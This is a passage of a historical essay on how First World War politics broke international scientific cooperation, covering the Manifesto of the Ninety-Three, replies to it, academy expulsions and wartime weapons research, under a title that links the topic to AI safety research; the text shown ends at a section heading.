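# The collapse of scientific internationalism in the First World War, and what it implies for AI safety research in wartime

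## How did scientists work across borders before 1914?

The First World War broke up an international community of scientists that had taken about half a century to build. Until the summer of 1914, researchers in Europe and America read one another's journals, met at congresses and sent delegates to a common association of academies. Within months, most ties between scientists on opposing sides had broken. After the war, scientists on the winning side excluded those on the losing side from the new international bodies until 1926. The episode raises the question of what happens to an international research community when its members' countries fight. Researchers in rival countries now face a version of that question in AI safety, the work of finding, measuring and preventing harmful behaviour or misuse of AI systems.

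The war divided the scientific countries into three camps. The Central Powers were Germany, Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire and Bulgaria. The Allies were France, Britain, Belgium, Italy, the United States from 1917, and the countries that fought beside them, such as Japan and Canada. The Neutrals were chiefly the Netherlands, Switzerland, Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Spain. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018), an economic study of the collapse in scientific cooperation, uses much the same division for the years after the war, because the victors' scientists kept applying it. Russia fits this division poorly because it fought with the Allies but left the war after the 1917 revolution.

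| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1899 | Delegates at Wiesbaden agree to form the International Association of Academies (IAA) |
| 1902 | The International Catalogue of Scientific Literature begins to appear |
| End of July 1914 | The war begins |
| 4 October 1914 | 93 German scholars and artists defend Germany's conduct of the war in the appeal "To the Civilized World", the Manifesto of the Ninety-Three |
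| November 1918 | The armistice ends the fighting |
| July 1919 | Allied scientists found the International Research Council (IRC) in Brussels, under statutes that bar the Central Powers |
| 1922 | The Allied majority in the IRC rejects a Neutral proposal to let them in |
| June 1926 | The IRC lifts the bar and invites them to join; the German academies decline |
| 1931 | The International Council of Scientific Unions replaces the IRC |

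### Journals, catalogues, congresses and joint bodies

Iaria and colleagues used the leading directory of university teachers to count 36,777 professors at 973 universities in 1914, up from 23,917 at 569 universities in 1900. Between those years, under 3% of scientists in the Allied and Central countries moved abroad, and only about 1% moved to a country that would be on the opposing side in the war. Scientists therefore had to share most knowledge across borders on paper or at meetings.

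Journals were a scientist's main way to learn what others had found and to build a reputation. *The dream that never dies* (Fox, 2017) describes how, during the nineteenth century, publication in specialised journals came to count for much more in academic careers, and letters and conversation for less. Private letters no longer built a reputation, but scientists still wrote to one another to ask about a method or send a copy of a paper.

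Journals also arrived quickly. Harvard's librarians stamped each issue with the date it arrived, and Iaria and colleagues used these stamps to calculate the delay after publication. Before the war, *Nature* took about 10 days to arrive from Britain. The *Comptes Rendus*, the proceedings of the French Academy of Sciences, took about 21 days. The *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie*, a German chemistry journal, took about 26, so a chemist at Harvard could begin work on a German result within a month of publication. Scientists elsewhere may have waited longer, since Harvard had one of the richest university libraries anywhere.

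Scientists struggled to keep up with the number of new papers. The Scottish physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, alone wrote some 700, and Fox asks how even specialists in Thomson's fields could have followed them all. Publishers and academies responded with abstracts and indexes. One of the first abstracting journals, the German *Chemisches Zentralblatt*, dated from 1830. The largest index was the International Catalogue of Scientific Literature, which ran from 1902 to 1914 and was coordinated by the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science. Each year it listed new publications in seventeen disciplines, including nearly all scientific papers, with tables of contents in English, German, French and Italian. A researcher could look up a subject and learn what colleagues abroad had published on it, even in journals his library did not buy.

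Bigg, Reinisch and colleagues (2023) point out in *The art of gathering* that congresses let scientists share know-how that could not be conveyed in writing, and that people come to trust a finding partly by meeting those who produced it. They argue that from the middle of the nineteenth century, scientists formed their communities largely at conferences. Easier travel and the growth of professional groups with interests that crossed borders helped conferences multiply. One count of private international conferences on all subjects rises from ten in the 1840s to 985 in the years 1900 to 1909. Many of these meetings also set rules. Zoologists, botanists and chemists used them to agree on names, and physicists to agree on units, so that a chemist reading a foreign paper, for example, would know which compound a name referred to.

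Some sciences needed permanent international arrangements. Geodesy (the measurement of the Earth's shape) and meteorology were of little use unless observers everywhere pooled their readings. In 1875 governments set up the International Bureau of Weights and Measures just outside Paris to keep common standards. The *Carte du Ciel*, a project begun in Paris in 1887 to map millions of stars, needed more than one observatory because none could see both hemispheres of the sky. Twenty-two observatories around the world took part, and all committed to following the same procedures and exchanging results regularly.

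Twenty-three new international organisations for particular sciences appeared between 1860 and 1899, according to *A History of Universalism* (Somsen, 2008), and more followed. In 1905 the American astronomer George Ellery Hale, who later helped design the Allied-led order that shut German scientists out, brought solar researchers together in an international union. Its last meeting before the war was in Bonn in 1913.

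### The International Association of Academies

The IAA stood above these specialised bodies. An academy was a society of eminent scholars who elected their own members, and in most countries it had the standing of a national institution. The IAA's ten founders were the Royal Society in London and the academies of Berlin, Göttingen, Leipzig, Munich, Vienna, Paris, Rome, St Petersburg and Washington. It had two sections, one for natural science and one for literature, antiquities and philosophy. Its membership had roughly doubled by 1913.

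Delegates met in a general assembly every three years, and leadership of the Association passed from one academy to the next along with the assembly. Paris hosted the first in 1901, followed by London, Vienna, Rome and St Petersburg. Berlin's turn came after the St Petersburg assembly of 1913, so a German academy was in charge when war broke out.

The leading academy had little power. The assembly could endorse a project, appoint a committee to plan it and recommend it to governments. It could not oblige a member to take part, and it had no income, so the academies or their governments paid for whatever it approved. The academies of Paris and Berlin took on a joint edition of the works of the philosopher Leibniz in this way. The Association also fostered the International Brain Commission of 1903, which, according to World Neurology's *The International Brain Commission (1903-1914)*, played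 an important part in the international organisation of neurology. These useful projects depended on the continued goodwill of the countries behind them, because the Association had no staff or fund to continue a project if two members stopped cooperating.

Scholars nonetheless badly wanted a seat, as shown by the letters and minutes that the British Academy has published about its founding. In November 1899 the secretaries of the Royal Society wrote to distinguished men of letters to explain the terms of entry. A society for a single subject did not qualify as an academy, and each country could generally have only one academy in each section. Britain had no academy for history, philosophy and languages, so it would be unrepresented in the literary section.

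The Royal Society spent more than a year considering whether to admit these subjects itself, but a special meeting of its Fellows opposed the idea in May 1901. Seven weeks later, a group of scholars met at the British Museum, where the classicist Sir Richard Jebb urged immediate action "from the standpoint of National prestige". The meeting resolved unanimously that Britain should have a society that met the Association's requirements. The new academy received its royal charter in 1902, within three years of the Association's first conference. The Association had led a major power to create a national institution without being able to pay or compel anyone.

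### Germany's place in the system

Germany was the exception to the rule of one academy per country. It held four of the ten founding places, and with Vienna the future Central Powers held half. Germany had several academies because its learning had grown up in separate kingdoms and states, each with its own, but its share of places also matched the country's scientific standing. Before the war German scientists had received more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, Iaria and colleagues report, against 20% for Britain and 15% for France. The prizes dated only from 1901, so these shares rest on a few dozen laureates at most. Nine of the 24 physicists at the first Solvay Conference, a very select meeting in 1911, also came from the Central Powers.

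German was also the leading language of science, Fox writes, with English second and French third. Few scientists were fluent in all three. No government or academy would have accepted a rival's language as the common one for congresses and journals, so some reformers turned to invented languages such as Esperanto and its offshoot Ido.

The international associations for geodesy and for seismology, the study of earthquakes, also had their central bureaux in Germany. Observers in other countries relied on these offices to exchange information, so the system could not work as before without Germany. A document in the Royal Society's archives records the embarrassment this caused once the war had begun, when British scientists had to consider whether they could go on recognising the bureaux at all.

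### A golden age, or rivalry by other means?

Scientific internationalism is both the belief that science belongs to no nation and the practice of cooperating across borders through journals, congresses and joint organizations. Historians agree that the practice flourished before 1914, but they disagree about the belief and about how far scientists would have put it before their country.

The historian Elisabeth Crawford, whom Iaria and colleagues follow, called the period a golden age of internationalism in science. Plenty of evidence besides the number of meetings supports this description. Two Belgian lawyers, Paul Otlet and Henri La Fontaine, thought that peace depended on the free exchange of knowledge, so in 1895 they founded an institute in Brussels to catalogue all the world's information. By 1914 their staff had filled 11 million cards. La Fontaine won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1913.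 Fox counts two Germans among their allies, the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the astronomer Wilhelm Foerster, both leading figures in the peace movement.

Paul Forman and Brigitte Schroeder-Gudehus offer a different reading of the growth in international scientific bodies. Forman compared international science around 1900 to the Olympic Games, which celebrate human fraternity while awarding medals under national flags. Somsen takes up the comparison under the name "Olympic internationalism". A country that wants recognition for its scientific greatness needs an international standard to measure it by, and foreigners to acknowledge the result. Patriots therefore had good reason to build international bodies, so the spread of these bodies is not evidence that patriotism was weakening.

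Somsen contrasts this with the eighteenth century, when scholars thought of themselves as citizens of a "Republic of Letters", a fellowship of individuals across borders. Although Britain and France were at war for much of that century, their scientists kept sharing observations, and the academies in London and Paris kept electing honorary members from the enemy country. By 1900 this fellowship of individuals had become an association of nations. German scientists regarded their discoveries as proof of national greatness, and the Dutch described a run of successes in physics and chemistry as a second Golden Age, as though it continued the one in the seventeenth century.

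Forman's reading fits the British Academy's origins and the stalemate over language very well, but it fits the star map less well. Prestige may explain why an observatory wanted to join, but astronomers shared their readings because they couldn't make the map otherwise. Fox argues that cosmopolitan ideals and national interests had coexisted in a shifting balance since at least the seventeenth century. A chemist who wanted glory for Germany still had to publish where the French could read his work. On this view, much of the disagreement between Crawford and Forman disappears, because Crawford's phrase describes how much scientists exchanged and Forman's comparison describes why.

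The two readings explain 1914 differently. If scientists were deeply committed to internationalism, something must have overturned that conviction within weeks. But scientists who had always pursued national honour through international bodies could rally to their governments without changing their minds. Ostwald's conduct is hard to explain on the first reading. He had campaigned for peace and promoted Ido as a language for all scientists, yet in October 1914 he signed the Manifesto of the Ninety-Three. Somsen, following Schroeder-Gudehus, sees no sudden reversal in this, because passionate nationalism had always been part of such men's internationalism.

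## What did German scholars sign in October 1914, and how did their colleagues abroad respond?

Ostwald and 92 others signed the manifesto, which defended the German army's conduct in Belgium. Few of them could have known what the army had done there, and some had not read the text before signing.

### The invasion of Belgium

On 1 August 1914, the day Germany declared war on Russia, nine British professors, including the chemist William Ramsay and the physicist J. J. Thomson, protested in *The Times* against the prospect of Britain joining the war. They praised Germany's leading role in art and science and wrote that fighting it for the sake of Serbia and Russia would be "a sin against civilization". *Physiker im „Krieg der Geister“* ("Physicists in the 'War of Minds'"; Wolff, 2001) traces how quickly this goodwill disappeared.

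Three days after the protest, German troops marched into neutral Belgium on their way to France, and Britain declared war. Based on what they could read at home, most Germans believed that a ring of enemies had forced the war on them, and they blamed Britain above all. Some professors gave up their British honours, and 31 of them confirmed this on 7 September in a joint declaration suggested by the zoologist Ernst Haeckel. The physicist Philipp Lenard gave the proceeds of his Royal Society medal to the families of fallen soldiers. Wilhelm Wien, a Nobel laureate in physics at Würzburg, had already proposed on 23 August cancelling a radiology congress due in 1915, because he thought it impossible to work at ease with scholars from enemy countries.

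Meanwhile, the news from Belgium was turning opinion abroad against Germany. Advancing German troops shot civilians in one town after another and claimed that residents had fired on them. In late August they burned much of Louvain, a university town east of Brussels, including the university library with its books and medieval manuscripts. The historian Roy MacLeod notes that Rudyard Kipling wrote the poem "For All We Have and Are" in response to the fire.

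### The six denials

Germany's major newspapers printed the appeal "To the Civilized World" on 4 October. Its organisers prepared it in at least ten languages and posted it in thousands of letters to scholars, artists, clergymen and politicians in neutral countries. One collection of historical documents lists it as Wilamowitz (1914), *The Manifesto of the Ninety-Three*, under the name of the classical scholar Ulrich von Wilamowitz-Moellendorff. The appeal protests against the enemy's "lies and calumnies", then continues with six paragraphs that all begin "It is not true".

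| "It is not true that..." | Reasons the signatories gave |
|---|---|
| Germany is guilty of causing the war | Neither people, government nor Kaiser wanted it, and enemies attacked from three sides |
| Germany maliciously violated Belgian neutrality | France and Britain meant to violate it themselves, and Belgium had agreed |
| German soldiers harmed a single Belgian citizen or his property, except in desperate self-defence | Civilians ambushed the troops, mutilated the wounded and murdered doctors |
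| German troops wreaked brutal havoc in Louvain | Residents attacked them treacherously, so they had to fire on part of the town; they saved the Town Hall |
| Germany disregards international law in its warfare | Its army "knows no undisciplined cruelty", whereas Russians butchered women and children and the western enemies used expanding bullets |
| The struggle against German militarism is not a struggle against German culture | Without militarism, German culture would have perished long ago |

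The evidence on Belgium refutes the second, third and fourth denials. The 93 denied that Germany had violated Belgian neutrality, although the German Chancellor had told parliament two months earlier, on 4 August, that the invasion broke international law and that Germany would make good the wrong.

A pamphlet by the Kulturbund, a league of scholars and artists formed in October 1914 to win over foreign opinion, later contained evidence for the German scholars' claim that Belgium had sided with Britain. The pamphlet quotes a Belgian record of an April 1912 conversation in which a British military attaché said that Britain would have landed troops in Belgium during a recent crisis even without an invitation. But his reason was that Belgium could not have stopped a German army from marching through. The Belgian general he was speaking to objected that a landing would need Belgium's consent.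 The general would have had no reason to object if Belgium had already agreed to let the British in.

Historians have since estimated that German troops killed more than 5,000 civilians in Belgium in 1914, including about 250 residents of Louvain. They have found no organised campaign of civilian sniping that could explain so many deaths. Nervous soldiers often mistook shots from their own side for an ambush. The 93 signatories wrote that Louvain's Town Hall was safe but did not mention the library.

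The fifth denial is false for the same reasons as these three, whatever Russian troops did in the east. Historians still argue over how to divide the blame for the war, so the events in Belgium can't settle the first. The sixth is an opinion about German culture, which no evidence could have refuted. It still did harm, because in it the signatories told foreigners to treat the army and the universities as one.

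### Who wrote it, and who signed

Wilamowitz signed the manifesto but probably did not write it. Tel Aviv University's *Aufruf an die Kulturwelt*, a short reference article based on a 1996 history by Jürgen and Wolfgang von Ungern-Sternberg, credits the first draft to the playwright Ludwig Fulda. The novelist and playwright Hermann Sudermann reworked it, and the two men finished it with Georg Reicke, a mayor of Berlin. The article also names Captain Heinrich Löhlein, who ran the German navy's intelligence office, as one of the main instigators. If so, readers abroad were wrong to think that angry professors had written the appeal spontaneously.

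The article is a weak source by itself, but other evidence supports it. In November 1914 Fulda, Reicke and Sudermann jointly wrote to the signatories to ask for further help, according to Wolff. Five years later an American journalist still wrote that Sudermann was generally thought to be the author. Wilamowitz did write a similar declaration, published twelve days after the manifesto, and somebody may have confused the two.

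The same journalist, the Hague correspondent of the New York *Evening Post*, also asked signatories how they had come to sign. His article, *Echo of a Famous Manifesto*, survives in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. The conductor Felix Weingartner showed him a telegram he had received in Switzerland on 19 September 1914. It asked Weingartner to sign a protest against foreign lies and continued, "Haste imperative. Please don't require text." Weingartner wired his consent. The theatre director Max Reinhardt agreed over the telephone after Reicke had pressed him, also without seeing the text.

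The economist Lujo Brentano was more careful at first. He was in Florence, angry at what the Italian papers were printing about German soldiers, when a colleague telegraphed for his signature. Brentano replied that he must see the text before signing. The reply was that the text could not be telegraphed abroad, but that several people he had every reason to trust had already signed. He wired back one word, *Meinetwegen* ("if you like"), and forgot the matter until a furious protest arrived from France.

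Evidence from the war years makes these men's claims that they never read the text more credible, although they made them after Germany had lost, when it was convenient to do so. Einstein told the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz in August 1915 that the physicist Max Planck and the chemist Emil Fischer had signed without knowing exactly what the text contained. Organisers told the mathematician Felix Klein that the wording was not yet final. They may have added the name of the astronomer Wilhelm Foerster, Ostwald's old ally in the peace movement, without asking him.

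Fischer's name was also on the telegram that urged Weingartner not to ask for the text. If Einstein was right, Fischer had not read the manifesto himself, and the organisers were using his reputation to recruit others who would not read it either. Each new signature made the next easier to get, though nobody had to check the manifesto's claims before signing.

Wolff counts 15 natural scientists among the 93 signatories, including seven chemists and four physicists. MacLeod, who also includes medicine, lists twelve winners of Nobel Prizes in the sciences. Iaria and colleagues give 14, probably because they include two literature laureates who signed, the philosopher Rudolf Eucken and the playwright Gerhart Hauptmann. Four of MacLeod's twelve (Planck, Haber, Willstätter and Nernst) won their prizes later, so a reader in October 1914 could have recognised eight science laureates.

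The declaration that Wilamowitz wrote appeared on 16 October, and nearly all the teachers at Germany's 53 universities and technical colleges signed it. Wolff puts the number of names at more than 4,000, although other accounts give a little over 3,000. In an extract printed in the University of Stuttgart's *The Soldier at the Western Front*, the signatories declared that the army and the people shared a single spirit, that military service made young men fitter for science, and that the culture of all Europe depended on the victory of German "militarism". The 93 had defended particular acts of the army, about which they could in principle be right or wrong, whereas the university teachers pledged their whole profession to the army's success.

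### The replies

On 21 October *The Times* printed a reply from 117 British scholars, including Sir William Crookes, the president of the Royal Society, and the physicists Lord Rayleigh, William Henry Bragg and J. J. Thomson. Strictly speaking, they were answering a third text, an appeal from the German universities to universities abroad that had reached the press a few days earlier, but they knew the others too.

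The British scholars' reply, which the University of Stuttgart reprints as *Reply to the German Professors*, relied largely on diplomatic documents. They pointed out that the German government had published only a selection of its correspondence from the weeks before the war, and said their German colleagues should try to get the rest. They reminded the Germans that "it is the duty of learned men to make sure of their facts". France had promised on 31 July to respect Belgian neutrality, but Germany had refused to say whether it would. They also mentioned Louvain's library, which the 93 had not. The British scholars expressed "real and deep admiration" for German science, but they concluded that Germany had now been revealed as the common enemy of Europe.

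They did not fully meet their own standard. Wolff finds that they followed the British government's line throughout. They also presented Nietzsche, the historian Treitschke and General von Bernhardi as representative of German opinion, although Treitschke had been dead for nearly twenty years and, according to the Kulturbund, hardly anyone in Germany had heard of Bernhardi's books. The Kulturbund also showed that the British had cut from a quotation the German government's explanation that it could not restrain Austria because Austria's vital interests were at stake.

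Those points were fair, but the Kulturbund answered the main one poorly. It wrote that whether the published documents were complete was "of minor importance", because the real truth lay further back, in years of British efforts to encircle Germany. A few lines later it sensibly advised both sides to avoid a final judgement, since nobody would be able to write a scientific account of the war's origins for a long time. The 93 had already passed such a judgement.

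Ramsay's views changed faster than almost anyone's. In August he had called war with Germany a sin against civilization. In October he wrote in *Nature*, the leading British science journal, that Germans had not made the greatest advances in science and that restraining Germany would spare the world a great deal of mediocre work. His complaint had shifted from Belgium to German science itself. Ramsay had worked with German chemists for decades and knew how good they were, so the letter is hard to read as a considered opinion.

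The French Academy of Sciences responded similarly that autumn, declaring that the Latin and Anglo-Saxon peoples had produced most of the great figures in science over the previous three centuries. It later removed signatories of the manifesto from its membership. The economist Yves Guyot, who had sent Brentano the furious protest, also published a reply with a colleague. It appears with the German appeals and the British answer in a *New York Times* collection available online from Project Gutenberg.

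The organisers had cared most about neutral readers, but the appeal did badly with them. In the still-neutral United States, Samuel Church, president of the Carnegie Institute in Pittsburgh, replied in print that he felt pity at how insistently Germans were seeking America's good opinion, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past headed *American Verdict on the War*. When the naturalist John Burroughs wrote in the *New York Tribune* accusing Germany of murder and arson, Wien sent the paper a rebuttal. He was sincere, and assured another correspondent abroad that "None of the accusations is true", although he had no evidence beyond what anyone in Würzburg could read in the newspapers.

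Wien also wrote to six of the British signatories whom he knew personally, sending the letters through the American consulate in Munich because the censor would not let them go via Switzerland. He told them that their declaration had ended his hope that Germans and Englishmen could soon resume their personal ties. Bragg sent a friendly reply in January 1915, writing that memories of German friendships "are still warm", even if it proved impossible to renew them. Neither man changed his position on the war, and a Norwegian colleague had to forward Wien's next letter.

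### The Manifesto to the Europeans

A few people in Berlin tried to answer the 93. Georg Friedrich Nicolai, a professor of physiology, drew up a "Manifesto to the Europeans" with Einstein and Foerster. Foerster's name was on both manifestos, which fits the suspicion that he had never agreed to the first.

The "Manifesto to the Europeans" said that no earlier war had so thoroughly broken off cultural cooperation, and that scientists and artists, who ought to have defended it, had so far talked as if they no longer wanted it. The manifesto did not argue about Belgium. It said the war would probably leave only losers, so educated people in every country should use their influence to keep the peace terms from causing further wars. Readers who agreed were asked to send in their signatures and help form a union of Europeans.

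According to the editors of *The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein*, the *Manifesto to the Europeans* was sent to a large number of professors, but only Otto Buek, a philosophy graduate who held no university post, was prepared to join its three authors in signing it. With only four names, there was no point in publishing it. It first appeared in 1917, in the introduction to a book that Nicolai published in Switzerland.

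Comparing four signatures with more than 3,000 exaggerates the unity of German academics. Some of the professors who received Nicolai's text sympathised with it but would not sign. It was safe to sign the official declarations, but refusing publicly could have serious consequences. Einstein was a Swiss citizen, which Wolff thinks is probably why nobody asked him to sign the manifesto of the 93. Nicolai, who was serving as an army doctor, lost his rank and went to a remote garrison, and in 1918 he escaped to Denmark by aeroplane. When he returned to teaching in Berlin in the autumn of 1919, rioting students broke up his first lecture. The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein record that nationalists in the audience stopped him twice more in January 1920 because they regarded him as a deserter.

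### Why the manifesto did so much damage

Governments on both sides published falsehoods in 1914, but these did not ruin the reputations of individual chemists. In May 1915, Lorentz explained to Wien why this text was different. He did not mind that German scholars had stood by their country, and he thought nobody could have reproached them for a patriotic address to their students. He would even have accepted the words "We cannot believe it". But they had written "It is not true", solemnly asserting things they could not have known.

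The complaint hurt because it was about method. Strangers trust a scientist's word because they assume he has checked his claims. The 93 signatories asked foreigners to believe them on that basis, pledging "our names and our honor", but they had checked nothing. A reader in Holland or Sweden who knew that Belgian civilians were dead had to conclude that these men either were lying or would sign anything, and both were reasons not to trust them as colleagues.

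German scholars could plead ignorance in October 1914, when few reliable reports reached Germany, but that excuse weakened over the following months as colleagues in neutral countries offered them evidence. In November Lorentz and the physicist Paul Ehrenfest, who both taught in the Netherlands, sent several German physicists a Dutch doctor's report that contradicted the rumours of Belgian civilians mutilating German soldiers. The 93 had repeated those rumours as fact. Johannes Stark, one of the recipients, replied that he needed no such enlightenment and accused the senders of siding with the enemy. Wien did make an enquiry the following spring, when Lorentz pressed him to look into the alleged German war crimes, but he sent it to the Prussian War Ministry. The ministry, which had the strongest interest in denying the crimes, replied within three days.

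Wolff adds a second reason. Many critics abroad had tried to separate the Germany of Goethe from the Germany of the generals, and the signatories wanted to make that separation impossible. They succeeded, but instead of improving the army's reputation as they had intended, they damaged their own, and foreigners held the army's conduct against them for years.

The quarrel began before the manifesto. Professors had handed back their honours and Wien had given up on the radiology congress weeks before it appeared, and Ramsay's contempt for German science had little to do with its six paragraphs about Belgium. Ties would have frayed without it, but it gave Allied scientists a list of names, printed all over the world, that they could cite after the war when they argued for shutting Germans out. MacLeod observes that historians often treat it as the point after which Allied and American scientists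 saw no alternative to all-out war with the Central Powers. That probably overstates its influence, but few other documents gave people who already wanted a break such a good reason for one.

### Who took it back

Planck was the first prominent signatory to qualify the manifesto in public. Lorentz discussed it with him in Berlin in the spring of 1915 and suggested a dignified, unpolemical statement that Germans regarded other cultures as the equals of their own and hoped to work with them again. Planck took almost a year to act on this. He wrote an open letter to Lorentz in February 1916, on behalf of himself and four other scholars, and a Dutch newspaper published it that April. Planck explained that the manifesto's wording had given people a wrong idea of what its signatories believed. He said they had meant to stand by their country and could not answer for every act of every German. He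 added that some parts of intellectual and moral life lay beyond the struggle between nations.

Planck qualified the statement he had signed but withdrew none of its six denials. Almost no other signatory risked as much during the war.

Signatories found it much easier to express regret once the war was over. The pacifist jurist Hans Wehberg wrote to those still alive to ask whether they stood by the text, and he published the results in 1920. Newspapers reported his figures differently. An American report, Utah Digital Newspapers' *Tragic Mistake*, gives 78 people still alive, of whom 39 expressed regret, 16 stood by the manifesto and 23 did not answer. A cable in the Wanganui Chronicle, *The Kultur Manifesto* (1920), lists 18 dead, 48 who recanted, 16 who refused and 17 who were silent, which adds up to 99 people, although there were only 93 signatories. A third version, which Tel Aviv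 University takes from the *New York Times* of 1921, has about 60 regretting and 16 standing firm. That leaves hardly anyone silent, so somebody probably counted silence as regret.

The American figures are the safest to use because they add up. By those figures, half of the survivors said they were sorry, well short of the large majority in the third version. Their reasons varied. Some, like Brentano, regretted trusting the organisers. The writer Herbert Eulenberg explained that the 93 had honestly believed Germany had been attacked. Wehberg thought false pride kept others from admitting their mistake in public.

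Neutral Sweden's Academy of Sciences was willing to honour signatories whom Allied scientists were keeping out of their new organisations. In the early summer of 1920, Planck, Haber and Willstätter, who had all signed, took the ferry to Sweden together to receive their Nobel Prizes. *Welch ein deutscher Sieg!* ("What a German victory!") (Metzler, 1996) describes the journey.

All three versions of the survey report that 16 signatories would not retract. The American report names four of them: the historians Eduard Meyer and Max Lenz, the archaeologist Wilhelm Dörpfeld, and Siegfried Wagner, the composer's son. Sudermann told the journalist in 1919 that the manifesto contained "the simple truth as we saw it", and that the intellectuals would be the first to recant if anyone proved the official accounts false. One of the 16 told Wehberg that he had reread the text sentence by sentence and had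 not found a single line he could not still sign.

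## Which scientific contacts stopped during the war, and which continued?

Contact between scientists on opposing sides broke down for four reasons: blockades and censors stopped the mail, academies expelled enemy members, governments put scientists to work on weapons, and some scientists came to loathe the other side. Some of these barriers lasted longer than others. The mail could recover once the fighting ended, but an academy had to vote to readmit a member it had expelled. A few contacts continued, and one brought Einstein's theory of gravity from Berlin to Cambridge in the middle of the war.

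### Blockade and censorship

Germany's main astronomy journal, the *Astronomische Nachrichten*, stopped reaching British astronomers almost as soon as the war began. In August 1914, the latest issue any of them had received was dated 22 July. The war also cut the telegraph service astronomers used for urgent news, according to Literary Hub's *Einstein and the Devastating Effects of WWI on Science*, an extract from a book by the historian Matthew Stanley. An observatory that found a comet sent a coded telegram to an office in Kiel, in northern Germany, which passed the news on to observatories around the world so that others could look for the comet quickly and everyone knew who had seen it first. With the cables to Germany cut, even neutral observatories could no longer reach one another through Kiel. Edward Pickering, who ran the Harvard Observatory, complained to Frank Dyson, Britain's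 Astronomer Royal, that astronomers had no official way left to announce a discovery.

Letters also stopped between scientists who had no quarrel. In the spring of 1915 the Italian mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita was helping Einstein with the mathematics of his unfinished theory of gravity. Their correspondence ended when Italy joined the Allies that May. The physiologist Jacques Loeb, who had emigrated from Germany to America in 1891, had three papers in press in Germany when the war began. According to Fangerau's *Biology and war*, he assumed they would never appear. Mail could still travel through a neutral country, as Wien's letters to his British friends did, but only if a censor let it pass.

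### Expulsions and resignations

The French academies were the first to expel Germans. The academy for history and languages, one of five in the Institut de France, removed four German members on 23 October 1914, less than three weeks after the manifesto appeared. The Academy of Sciences waited until March 1915, and its members were divided. MacLeod's *Der wissenschaftliche Internationalismus in der Krise* ("Scientific internationalism in crisis") gives the votes from the record of the academy's secret sessions. Members agreed by 22 to 15 that signatories should be removed, and later that month voted 19 to 4 to remove Fischer, Klein, the chemist Adolf von Baeyer and the anatomist Wilhelm Waldeyer.

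| Academy | What it did about enemy members |
|---|---|
| Institut de France, Paris | Expelled 17 of 45 Germans between October 1914 and May 1915 |
| Göttingen | Expelled Arthur Schuster, the German-born secretary of the Royal Society |
| Belgium | Waited until February 1919, then expelled all 11 Germans |
| Berlin | Voted 35 to 19 in July 1915 to postpone any action until after the war |
| Royal Society, London | Kept all 17 Germans, including four signatories |
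| St Petersburg | Kept its 54 Germans |

MacLeod gives the number of Germans in the French academies as 35. Grau gives 45 in *Die Preußische Akademie und die Wiederanknüpfung internationaler Wissenschaftskontakte nach 1918* ("The Prussian Academy and the resumption of international scientific contacts after 1918"). Grau's figure is better because Grau lists every member by name, and the list totals 45.

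The French Academy of Sciences removed only four of its 21 German members, for signing the manifesto, and kept others as eminent as the mathematician David Hilbert. In Belgium the German army had turned the academy's building into a hospital, so the members put off deciding whether to expel their German colleagues until the occupation was over. Four years after the French removals, they expelled all eleven German members because of their nationality. Only five of the eleven had signed the manifesto, and one of those, Baeyer, was already dead. The Belgian academy kept its Austrian and Hungarian members.

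Seven of the 14 French members of the Prussian Academy in Berlin resigned in 1915 and 1916. The chemist Henry Le Chatelier resigned on the day of the first vote in Paris. The mathematician Émile Picard resigned in April 1916, and three years later he became president of the International Research Council, which excluded German scientists.

The Royal Society made no such gesture, and it was ready to publish obituaries of German members who had signed the manifesto. In Berlin, Planck persuaded his colleagues to delay, arguing that reprisals would do lasting harm to the academies as a common European inheritance. The Berlin members probably also had a more practical reason, since their academy still ran the IAA and hoped to continue.

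Invasion can explain the anger in Paris and Brussels, but not the whole pattern. Russia was also fighting Germany on its own soil, yet the academy in St Petersburg expelled nobody, although Ostwald, Planck, Brentano and Wilamowitz were all members. Grau knows of no official discussion of expulsion there. When Russians did expel Germans, the government ordered it, as in 1914, when the education minister made the Moscow Psychological Society drop its German members.

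### Weapons work

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French lines. Fritz Haber, one of the 93 signatories, had planned the attack. He directed an institute for physical chemistry in Berlin, which he turned over to gas research. He also recruited scientists to serve with the gas troops at the front, including the physicists James Franck and Gustav Hertz and the chemist Otto Hahn. All three later won Nobel Prizes.

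Allied scientists soon did the same kind of work. The French Academy of Sciences happened to meet on 3 August 1914, the day Germany declared war on France, and set up six commissions on military problems. After Ypres it added one on poison gas and put 13 Paris laboratories to work. Many physiologists in Britain joined the effort, according to Physiology News, the magazine of the Physiological Society. The United States formed a committee on gas warfare early in 1917. By then, according to MacLeod, more than a fifth of the shells the Allies fired on the Western Front contained gas.

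American physicists worked mainly on finding submarines. *Mobilizing US physics in World War I* (Hagmann, 2017) describes how Ernest Rutherford and other British and French physicists came to Washington in May 1917 and told the Americans what they had learned. The most promising method was to send out ultrasonic pulses and listen for the echo from the hull, but nobody had a practical device ready before the armistice.

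This work could quickly change a scientist's position, as it did for the astronomer George Ellery Hale. In late 1914 he wrote warmly to a German colleague whom the army had called up, regretting that the man had been forced to leave his laboratory. By July 1915 Hale was urging America's National Academy of Sciences to offer its services in case of war with Germany. In 1916 he led the founding of the National Research Council, which organised American science for military purposes. His sympathy in 1914 was probably genuine, but he also called the war "the greatest chance we ever had" to advance research in America.

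Weapons work broke ties partly because it required secrecy. Early in 1917 the physicist Robert Millikan, Hale's deputy, warned the council's committees that physicists were too used to discussing their work with foreigners. Weapons work also gave scientists new partners, and international contact grew during these years, but only within each alliance. British, French and American researchers visited one another's laboratories and pooled results, and from December 1917 an American committee handled this exchange together with military and naval intelligence.

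*Reorganizing chemistry after World War I* (Fauque 2019) traces the idea of shutting Germany out of post-war science to the atrocities in Belgium, the manifesto and the gas attack at Ypres. The Allies' own use of gas did not weaken the idea, and their losses did not make them more forgiving. Henry Moseley, whose X-ray studies of the atom had made him one of Britain's most promising physicists, died at Gallipoli in August 1915, aged 27. Rutherford, his old teacher, wrote that Moseley would have served his country far better in a laboratory. Hale later used Moseley's death to argue that America should keep its talented researchers out of the trenches and put them to work on war research.

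### Hostility between colleagues

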